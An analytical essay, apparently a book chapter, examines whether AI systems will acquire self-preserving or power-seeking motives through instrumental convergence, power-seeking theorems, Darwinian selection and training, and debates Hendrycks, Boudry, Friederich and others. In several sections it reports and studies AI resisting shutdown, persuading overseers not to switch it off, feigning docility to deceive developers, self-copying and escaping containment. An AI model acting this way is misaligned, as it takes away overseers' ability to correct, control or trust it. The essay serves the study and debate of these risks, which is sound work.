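### Ten outcomes and an off switch

A simple calculation shows why many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome and that staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each of the ten outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome then has a one in ten chance of being the best, so an agent that picks the best outcome will avoid shutdown 90 per cent of the time. It can do this without fearing death or valuing survival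 for its own sake.

The 90 per cent depends on how we drew the values. If the agent doesn't care which of the nine outcomes it gets, they all have the same value, and the chance that staying on is better falls to 50 per cent. Developers also try to influence what a system values. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training has added 0.5 to the value of accepting shutdown. Staying on is then better only about 40 per cent of the time. The result is the same if training adds nothing but the effort or risk of resisting shutdown lowers the value of staying on by 0.5.

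An agent may also care about its actions themselves, not only their results. Someone who has promised to leave a party at ten may leave then, even if they could still have many interesting conversations. If a machine cares only about whether it complies or resists, it has two values to compare instead of ten, and without further information the chance that it resists is again 50 per cent. The same is true of an agent that looks only one step ahead, because it compares being off with being on and ignores what it could do later if it stayed on.

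It is less clear that an agent would seek resources if it could soon achieve its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, since each check makes success slightly more certain. Nothing in its goal counts against this extra checking, so a modest goal is reassuring only if the agent also has some reason to stop, as Gallow's agent does because it must avoid delay.

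### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general version of the ten-outcome result. They model the world as a set of states linked by the moves an agent can make, and a reward function gives each state a number. An agent's power in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged across many reward functions. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state from which nothing can change has a power of 1/2, a state that offers a permanent choice between two outcomes has a power of 2/3, and one that offers a choice among nine has a power of 9/10.

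Their main argument doesn't require the rewards to be random. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the ten outcomes, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other outcome produces a reward function that makes staying on best. Ten different rewards can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and only 362,880 of these give shutdown the highest reward. So whatever the ten rewards are, staying on is best in nine out of ten arrangements.

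Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, agents that maximise their average reward over the long run do best by seeking power under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game ends if a ghost catches the player, while staying alive keeps thousands of futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including those unrelated to the game's usual score. But more power isn't always better. In one small environment, they found that a move to a state with a power of 3/4 was less likely to be the best choice than a move to a state with a power of 2/3.

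Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theorems, which apply to perfect decision-makers that can see the whole state of a finite world. Real systems are rarely like that. "Most" also means most arrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. The same weighting problem came up in the dispute over counting schemers.

Turner later became much more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post that had presented the theorems, and called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of reward. In training, reward is a signal that changes a system, and the system need not end up wanting it. For example, the program that developers rewarded for reaching a coin learned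 to go right instead. So even if most reward functions favour staying on, it doesn't follow that most trained systems will want to stay on.

A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of perfect decisions. The result depends instead on whether changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For example, a rule that picks option A if a die shows one and option B otherwise isn't intelligent, but five of its six settings lead to B. A rule that always picks A has no such tendency. To apply the result to a trained system, one would need to know how its choices vary with its training, and whether developers have managed to make it accept shutdown whatever the setting.

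### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Philosophers have also questioned the step from what would help an agent to what it will do. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad says that he would find money useful too, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that the degree matters, since most people seek some money, but few would commit a serious crime for it and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Anyone who argues that AI will disempower everyone has to show that many agents would go that far, and the usefulness of power doesn't establish this.

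One reply is that getting power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say how large the drawbacks are for a machine without assuming something about its desires. This is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent would fail less often and take less time, and failure and delay are drawbacks for a great many goals.

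Gallow also tests the thesis by supposing that a superintelligence called Sia has random desires. In a single choice between any two acts, such desires favour each act equally often. When Sia must make a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

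The bias towards keeping desires works much like the ten-outcome case. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if each is equally likely to be the best, Sia will keep them two times out of three. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this one, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

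A bias towards having more choices can conflict with staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it survives. Random desires would usually favour playing, because more possible plans begin that way. The 90 per cent in the ten-outcome case therefore reflects how many outcomes each option leads to, and random desires would usually favour shutdown if it somehow led to more of them.

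Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not likely to say either.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that artificial agents will tend to seek power contains some truth but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a seat in parliament gives more power than a large fortune depends on what one wants to do. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since control over almost everything would help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence may therefore be a weak guide to today's systems but a better guide to much more powerful ones.

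### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is a way to predict what a system will do without knowing how it is built. One treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its goals, given what it believes. For example, one could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, which would take far too much work, or from its program, which requires a copy of the program. With the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it.

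The same reasoning predicts a good move by a grandmaster, Deep Blue or a chess-playing alien, even though they have almost nothing in common inside. This is the simplest form of the shared-problem ground. But whoever uses the stance has to supply the goals. Anyone who assumed that the chess program with the reversed sign was trying to win would predict its moves badly, although it is just as rational as the original.

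Dennett attributes basic desires to people and animals by asking what such a creature ought to want, such as survival, food and comfort. This is reasonable for creatures that natural selection produced, but applying it to a machine would assume human desires where we have no evidence for them. Instrumental convergence partly solves this problem because it lets an observer guess some of a machine's means without knowing its ends.

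The observer also has to know what the agent's goals cover. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its programmers defined. Pulling out a plug isn't a move in chess, so the program cannot have the goal of preventing it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, however fast they run. It is less reassuring about an agent that writes and runs software on the computer it runs on, because stopping a process is one of its available actions.

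### Is the agent itself modelled on animals?

The engineer Eric Drexler questions a deeper assumption in most of the arguments above, that an intelligent system is a single agent with one point of view, which carries out one sequence of actions and persists through time. Drexler thinks that people take this picture from animals, which have to keep one body alive long enough to reproduce. He considers even the rational agent of decision theory anthropomorphic, since theorists invented it as an idealised human being. Intelligence could be organised in other ways. One program might propose designs for a bridge, another might look for faults and a third might estimate the cost. Each would stop when it finished its job, and none would need longer-term plans that a shutdown could disrupt.

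If Drexler is right, instrumental convergence is less independent of human nature than it appears, because it applies only to systems that pursue goals as we do. The argument is still sound for those systems, which developers now build deliberately. They give an agent a goal, tools and a record of its progress, and leave it to work for hours. Thorstad notes that one premise of Carlsmith's argument about AI risk is that there will be strong incentives to build agents. One incentive is that companies will pay for machines that can complete whole tasks.

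Even so, these agents need not value their own survival as animals do. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so an agent may care little whether one particular copy survives as long as another can achieve its goal. It has a much stronger reason to resist someone who wants to change that goal.

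## Whether selection will give machines animal motives

An old dog that can no longer breed will still struggle if it falls into deep water. Natural selection explains the struggle. Instrumental convergence doesn't, because the dog has no project that drowning would interrupt. If similar selection acted on machines, they might acquire animal motives too, which is the shared-pressure reason to expect human motives in a machine.

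Zador and LeCun think the argument from natural selection doesn't apply to machines. In Scientific American they compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Animals have both intelligence and a survival instinct because natural selection favoured both, but engineers can build intelligence without the instinct. They suggest that if we had evolved from orangutans, which live mostly alone, we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance.

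Pinker agrees in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He says that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals because natural selection is competitive. A designed system, he says, could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The shmoos are a good reminder that a clever mind could be entirely self-sacrificing, but they aren't evidence of what developers will build. To predict that, Pinker, Zador and LeCun all rely on the premise that machines have not been through natural selection.

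### The case that AI is already evolving

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. The modern version of this argument is more careful. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection, none of which mentions genes or living things:

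- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI agents, so the agents will have different goals and abilities.
- **Retention, or heredity.** Each version resembles earlier ones. Developers usually modify existing systems, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse data and designs.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt the agents that work best, and rival companies imitate them.

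Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information and often harms others. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Selfishness in this sense does not require any intentions.

Hendrycks expects competition between the people who use AI agents to produce the same result. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Agents that gain influence and persuade their overseers not to switch them off will also tend to last. A new generation of software could take minutes, so this might happen very quickly.

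The weak point is the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄.

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying. Suppose that half of all agents accept being shut down (*z* = 1), the other half resist (*z* = 0), and copying is exact, so the second term is zero. If customers make three copies of each accepting agent and one of each resisting agent, the covariance is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 2. The share that accepts shutdown rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. If customers swap those numbers, the share falls to 25 per cent. Lewontin's conditions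 hold in both cases, so they don't determine which way selection will go.

### Degrees of Darwinism

This is close to the main objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but regard these as a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the standard cases of natural selection. The dimensions of this space include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Rabbits are a standard case, while most computer viruses are a marginal one because they multiply but hardly vary.

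AI systems differ from rabbits in several of these ways. A rabbit inherits its traits from two parents, while AI developers borrow ideas from any company that publishes them, so lines of descent mix. Mutations in rabbits are mostly small, but engineers can replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which results to keep.

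In domestication, people decide which animals breed. Breeders have produced many kinds of meek, obedient dogs, largely by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for bred animals as well as wild ones. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of relying on two meanings of natural selection, a broad one to show that AI is evolving and a narrow one, blind selection, to show that it will become selfish. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting motives.

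The word "selfish" has a similar problem. A cocker spaniel isn't selfish just because one could describe its genes as selfish manipulators that trick people into copying them by making puppies cute. Likewise, an assistant might spread to a billion phones because it did whatever its users asked, and yet have no wish to survive.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best-known experiment on selection for tameness began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after his death, described its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and graded its reactions as it grew up. They usually let no more than 5 per cent of males and about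 20 per cent of females breed. They didn't train the foxes, and they kept contact with people brief, so that differences in tameness would come from genes rather than experience.

By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the researchers added a new top grade, the "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people, as dogs do. Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth. By the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations, the figure was 70 to 80 per cent. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and it became more aggressive.

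Later criticism has mostly concerned the animals' bodies. Many accounts say that selecting for tameness also produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. White patches and some friendly behaviour were older than Belyaev's experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would take to tame a wild population. Its central result still holds, because both lines came from farm stock and changed in opposite directions when people chose different parents.

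The fox experiment is good evidence that competition to reproduce need not produce a drive to dominate. Competition was harsh, since most of the foxes failed to breed, yet the winners were the ones that licked people's hands. The experiment is weaker evidence that developers will succeed in making AI docile. A fox doesn't know what people are testing when they offer it food, but an AI might. The experimenters also selected only for tameness, whereas companies mostly want machines that are good at their jobs.

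Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. These systems would be domesticated in the technical sense but still very dangerous.

### What the market selects for

Companies may not be free to build docile AI if their rivals put profit first. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power, both dangerous technologies, became much safer despite competition. Airlines publish their safety records because passengers care about them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They argue that competition can favour safety if customers, regulators and courts punish companies that neglect it.

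This refutes the idea that competition always erodes safety, but the conditions behind the aviation result are hard to meet. A plane crash is obvious, and the victims include the airline's own customers. If an AI agent quietly cheats a third party on its owner's behalf, the owner may never find out, or may be pleased. Hendrycks notes that an agent can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful.

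In 2026, the evolution and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised a related objection in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They argue that even if companies select for docility, online platforms may select for engagement or for skill at evading filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, as when thousands of medieval farmers shaped their local crops. Because the breeders have so many different aims, Boudry argues, one selfish type of AI is less likely to win everywhere, and if some breeders want addictive products, the harm comes from human greed, as it does with cigarettes.

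Boudry is right about where the harm starts, but breeders also get traits that nobody wanted. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for one version of this, in which people keep their favourite animals without intending to change the breed. Boudry himself describes current AI systems as sycophantic, though few customers would probably ask for flattery outright. Still, selection by human approval seems more likely to produce a drive to win people's favour than a drive to dominate them.

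Müller and colleagues also think the analogy with farm animals fails when it comes to intelligence. Thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, but selecting AI for cognitive ability may make it better at deceiving people and escaping, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control. This comparison is weak because an agent that runs software can act on the tools people use to control it, while a chess computer can't. Greater ability doesn't give AI a motive to escape, but it would make any such motive matter more.

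### Selecting what nobody understands

Engineers know how a jet engine works, but they understand much less about what goes on inside a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich accept that this difference matters for safety, but point out that for most of history breeders didn't understand how their methods worked either. Farmers knew nothing about DNA, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous. Selection without understanding is still not blind, because the breeder chooses which animals or plants to keep.

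The Lenape potato shows how selection can produce a harmful trait unintentionally, without producing selfish motives. American breeders released it in the 1960s because it made excellent crisps, and withdrew it in 1970 after researchers found that it contained dangerous levels of natural toxins. The breeders hadn't selected for toxicity, but they had tested for the traits they wanted and missed the toxins.

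Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main point about controlled breeding, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), is that people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and so are likely to miss rare, catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports them. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of a million, 10,000 test tasks have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but over a hundred million real tasks it would happen about a hundred times. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes the risk but answers again that all breeding had this limitation until recently. That is a fair reply to the claim that judging systems only by their behaviour makes them selfish, but it doesn't address the failures that testing would miss.

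### Is the argument from deception circular?

Unlike a fox being bred for tameness, an AI that understood its situation might pretend to be tame. If it were already somewhat selfish, it could work out that developers would remove selfish systems, and hide its motives until it was safe to act on them. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that the argument risks being circular, because it presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. A properly Darwinian explanation would also need deceptive systems to gradually become more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

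The charge succeeds against the claim that deception explains where selfishness comes from, but not against the more modest claim that deception would protect selfishness that had some other origin. Natural selection explains whether a trait spreads, not how it first appears, so a Darwinian argument can start with a variant that arose by chance. An AI might also begin with a motive to protect itself because survival helped with its task, or because it had learned the motive from human writing. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave the first of these two reasons, known as instrumental convergence, outside the scope of their paper. That is reasonable in a paper about natural selection, but it means they haven't ruled out the most obvious source of the selfishness that deception would hide.

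Weeding has also bred a kind of deception. For centuries, farmers in Asia have pulled barnyard grass out of their rice fields by hand. They removed the plants they could recognise, so those that looked most like rice survived. Over many generations, this made some barnyard grass very hard to tell from rice seedlings. The grass didn't need any wish to deceive for this to happen.

The grass seeded itself, and farmers controlled its reproduction only by weeding, whereas developers choose which AI models to copy. But a hidden trait could still spread if developers copied a model for its other qualities. If they discarded only the models whose faults they could see, they would be selecting models much as the farmers selected grass.

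Boudry has since added that apparent deception in a language model is not real deception. In biology, a deceiver gains a reproductive advantage, whereas he thinks a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. But a motive is only a lasting disposition, so a model that reliably misled people in certain circumstances would have a motive to mislead, whether or not it gained such an advantage. Misleading people may also give a model some advantage of this kind, since developers use people's ratings of its replies to train later versions.

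### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection would probably make AI systems selfish if they copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power over many generations. Such systems might also resist anyone who tried to switch them off. The two philosophers call them "feral," the word biologists use for domestic animals that have regained control of their own breeding.

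In small-scale experiments, selection has produced programs that exploit others. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a sealed-off computer world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Copying errors soon produced parasites of only 45 instructions, which had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. Nobody designed the parasites, and they were too simple to plan.

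Tierra's parasites also show that blind selection produces motives that suit the competitors' circumstances, which may differ from those of animals. Male elephants fight because they compete for mates, which software does not do. Even the fear of death might not recur in its animal form. A worker bee will die to defend its hive because its close relatives carry the same genes. Copies of a program can be identical, so selection could favour one that readily let itself be deleted if that helped the others spread. A feral AI would probably seek resources, as animals do, but it might not share their attachment to their own lives.

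A feral AI would also start with traits that people had given it. One reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people shaped, and that they are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can limit how well an organism thrives in the wild, although many species manage to return. An escaped assistant might therefore remain docile for a while, and how long would depend on how fast it reproduced and how much its copies varied.

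Researchers disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also warn that any imperfect attempt to contain such systems would select for the ones best at escaping, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the others. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the line between breeding and ecosystem will be hard to police until someone makes it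 measurable.

### When AI helps to build its successor

Boudry and Friederich wrote that people fully controlled the reproduction of AI systems. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. That is still true in the sense they meant, but people now do less of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents as separate measurements, which is sensible because one could change without the other.

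An AI could lead a research project without deciding which models to release, copy or retire. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. An outside assessment found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Faster development does not make the process more Darwinian, because people are still doing the selecting, as breeders do.

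More research by AI would make the process less Darwinian in one respect, because a capable AI researcher can predict what a change will do and so needs less blind trial and error. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, is an intermediate case. Müller and colleagues present it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which agents produce offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect that even an AI in charge of its own improvement would use foresight to direct its changes.

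They may be right, but their reassurance about docility depended on humans being the breeders. We can expect people to prefer obedient machines because disobedient ones would harm them. If an AI chose the traits of its successors, the results would depend on that AI's preferences, which we couldn't infer from the history of dogs and foxes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are so uncertain about alignment, a concern that applies even without natural selection.

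A language model can pass traits to another model through training data that seems unrelated to them, which brings AI development somewhat closer to natural selection. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same original model on the numbers alone. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent before the training. In another test, the first model had learned to behave badly, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with under 1 per cent for models trained on numbers from well-behaved models.

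The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it resembles inheritance more than infection. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. Still, developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and these experiments show that a model can inherit a trait that nobody chose to pass on and nobody could find by reading the data.

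Unnoticed inheritance meets only one of Lewontin's conditions. A fondness for owls would spread by selection only if it led developers to use more of the owl-loving model's output, and there is no reason to think it would. For now, AI's growing role in building its successors makes the process less supervised but not much more Darwinian. That could change if models also began to choose the training data. If a model preferred examples written in its own style, and its successor inherited both the style and the preference, the preference would spread because it caused itself to be copied. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if people still approved every release. Developers could check for it by having an unrelated model choose the data for a second successor and comparing the two successors.

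## How training a machine differs from evolving an animal

Most of the shaping of a machine's motives happens within a single training run, before anyone chooses which finished models to copy or retire. How closely such a run resembles evolution matters to two separate arguments. If the resemblance is close, training might give machines animal motives. We might also learn from evolution what tends to go wrong when trial and error produces a mind, even if the resulting motives are nothing like ours.

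### Between the engineer and the tinkerer

AI systems are only partly engineered. Engineers write the training program, choose the data and decide what earns a high score, but the program finds the network through a long search. The engineers can print out the network's numbers, as many as a trillion of them, but can't read them like a blueprint.

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) argued that natural selection works more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer works to a plan, with materials and machines made for the job, and comes close to the best product that the technology of the day allows. A tinkerer makes something workable out of string, scraps of wood and old cardboard, without knowing in advance what it will be. The results of evolution have flaws that a good engineer would not accept. Jacob quotes one of Darwin's examples, the bee whose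 own sting kills it.

AI developers are engineers in some of these respects, since they can partly foresee the product. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power, as the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. But developers can predict how well a model will score without knowing how it will get that score or what else it will be disposed to do. They also use chips and software built for the purpose, but much of their raw material was made for other purposes. People wrote the novels, recipes and quarrels in the training data for other people, and hardly any of these writers meant to shape a machine's motives.

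Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing something well without understanding it. In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, he compares an Australian termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, which it closely resembles. Gaudí had plans and a team to carry them out, while no termite understands what it is helping to build. Dennett sorts such processes by how much comprehension they involve, whether control is local or global, and whether the search is random or directed. Traditional boatbuilders who copy the boats that come back from sea fall between the termites and Gaudí. Their boats become more seaworthy even if the builders are wrong about why.

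AI developers are like boatbuilders who can calculate, after each voyage, how shaving any plank would have changed the boat's speed. They would improve their boats very quickly but might still not know why a boat sails well. Dennett, in *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, similarly describes deep learning systems as black boxes that usually give the right answer, though nobody understands in detail how.

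In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer. This is a fair description of how the network comes about, but it leaves out that people write the scoring rule and can change it during training. Jacob warned that attempts to explain every kind of change by something like natural selection were bound to fail, because the rules differ at each level. The comparison has to be checked one feature at a time.

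### Rewards, changes and feedback

Animals get their dispositions from two processes, natural selection and their own learning, and training resembles each of them in different ways.

| | Natural selection | An animal's own learning | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | Leaving descendants | Whatever the brain finds rewarding, such as sweetness | Predicting text, then scoring well on tasks and ratings |
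| What changes | The mix of genomes in a population | Connections in one brain | The weights (adjustable numbers) of one network |
| What carries over | Genes, but almost nothing the parents learned | Memories and habits until death, and some knowledge through culture | Everything in the weights, from each step to the next |
| How often feedback arrives | About once a generation | Perhaps 1.2 billion times in 20 years | At every step, perhaps a million times in a large run |
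| Whether a designer can foresee, inspect and intervene | No designer | Parents and teachers can, a little | Foresee and inspect in part, intervene at any step |

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but no animal can sense how many descendants it is likely to have. It learns instead from sensations such as sweetness, warmth and pain. A language model's learning is tied more directly to its developers' criterion, because the training program calculates each adjustment from the penalty or score itself. However, the score is still an imperfect measure of what the developers hoped to capture.

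The two processes also differ in how much they can specify. Each of the human genome's three billion letters carries at most two bits, so the genome would fit into 750 megabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, over 2,500 times as much. Dennett puts the number of neurons in a human brain at about 100 billion, far more than the number of letters in the genome, so the genome can't contain a wiring diagram. It has to specify how to grow a brain that learns, and some fairly simple cues for what to find rewarding. Training sets the weights directly, so it can build detailed knowledge into the finished system.

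Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain that updates itself only twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Humans partly escaped this loss through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Nobody knows how to count a brain's updates, and Pope assumes that each is worth about as much as one evolutionary step. But even if his figure is a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster. A training run has no such bottleneck between generations, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left.

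Despite all this, selection and training can push in the same direction. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under a handful of assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the gradient, or slope, of fitness. The Price equation shows how. If copying is exact, only its selection term remains. If individuals differ only slightly, the number of copies they leave rises or falls with the trait in almost a straight line. Let *s* be the slope of that line. The covariance is then *s* times the variance of the trait, so

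Δz̄ = *s* Var(*z*)/w̄.

The average moves towards whatever leaves more copies, and moves faster where the slope is steeper. Gradient descent adjusts each weight θ by a similar rule:

Δθ = −η ∂*L*/∂θ.

Here *L* is the penalty, ∂*L*/∂θ is how steeply it rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step.

Only the first formula includes the variance. Selection depends on differences between individuals, so a population of identical animals would not change, whereas training needs only one network. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight at once, using a few times as much computation as running the network. Testing a trillion weights one at a time would take a trillion runs.

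The speed of feedback affects which motives are likely to arise. An animal that chooses its food badly and one that chooses its mate badly both leave fewer young, and the number of offspring does not show which mistake was made. Selection therefore tends to produce broad dispositions that are useful over a lifetime, such as a fear of injury. A training program can correct a single bad sentence, so it relies less on a general drive to get a particular result, although it may still produce one if that drive raises the score.

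Developers can also stop a training run, test the model, change the data and start again, which nobody could do while our ancestors were evolving. This process helps only with faults that the tests reveal.

### Cells that have to earn a living

Dennett has another reason for doubting that computers will care about things as animals do. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, an interview for the website Edge, he still maintains that the brain is a computer, but one very different from those people are used to. He had described the main difference in *Competition in the brain* (2008). In an ordinary computer, every circuit gets all the power it needs and a scheduler gives each program its turn, so no part risks starving. Neurons, however, descend from single-celled organisms that had to fend for themselves, and Dennett came to believe that they still compete for energy and raw materials. They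 succeed by becoming influential in the brain's networks.

He thinks people dimly sense this difference when they say that a computer could never care about anything. In his view, a computer doesn't have to care because its "internal economy has no built-in risks or opportunities", and silicon itself is no obstacle to caring.

Dennett's evidence is that brains readily reorganise themselves. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sutured two of a monkey's fingers together, and within weeks the area of cortex that represented them had shrunk and part of it had taken on other functions. When he removed the sutures, the areas soon returned to roughly their earlier size. *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* quotes Dennett's explanation from the interview, which treats neurons as tiny agents that have lost their jobs. On his account, a neuron without work stops receiving the chemicals that sustain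 it, so it has to find something else to do or die.

One reader replied that a process that merely balances loads could produce the same reorganisation. Some computer programs store data in branching structures and rebalance them whenever one branch grows too long. The program only applies a few local rules, though the result looks purposeful. The experiments don't show which description fits neurons better, since idle cortex would take on new functions under either one.

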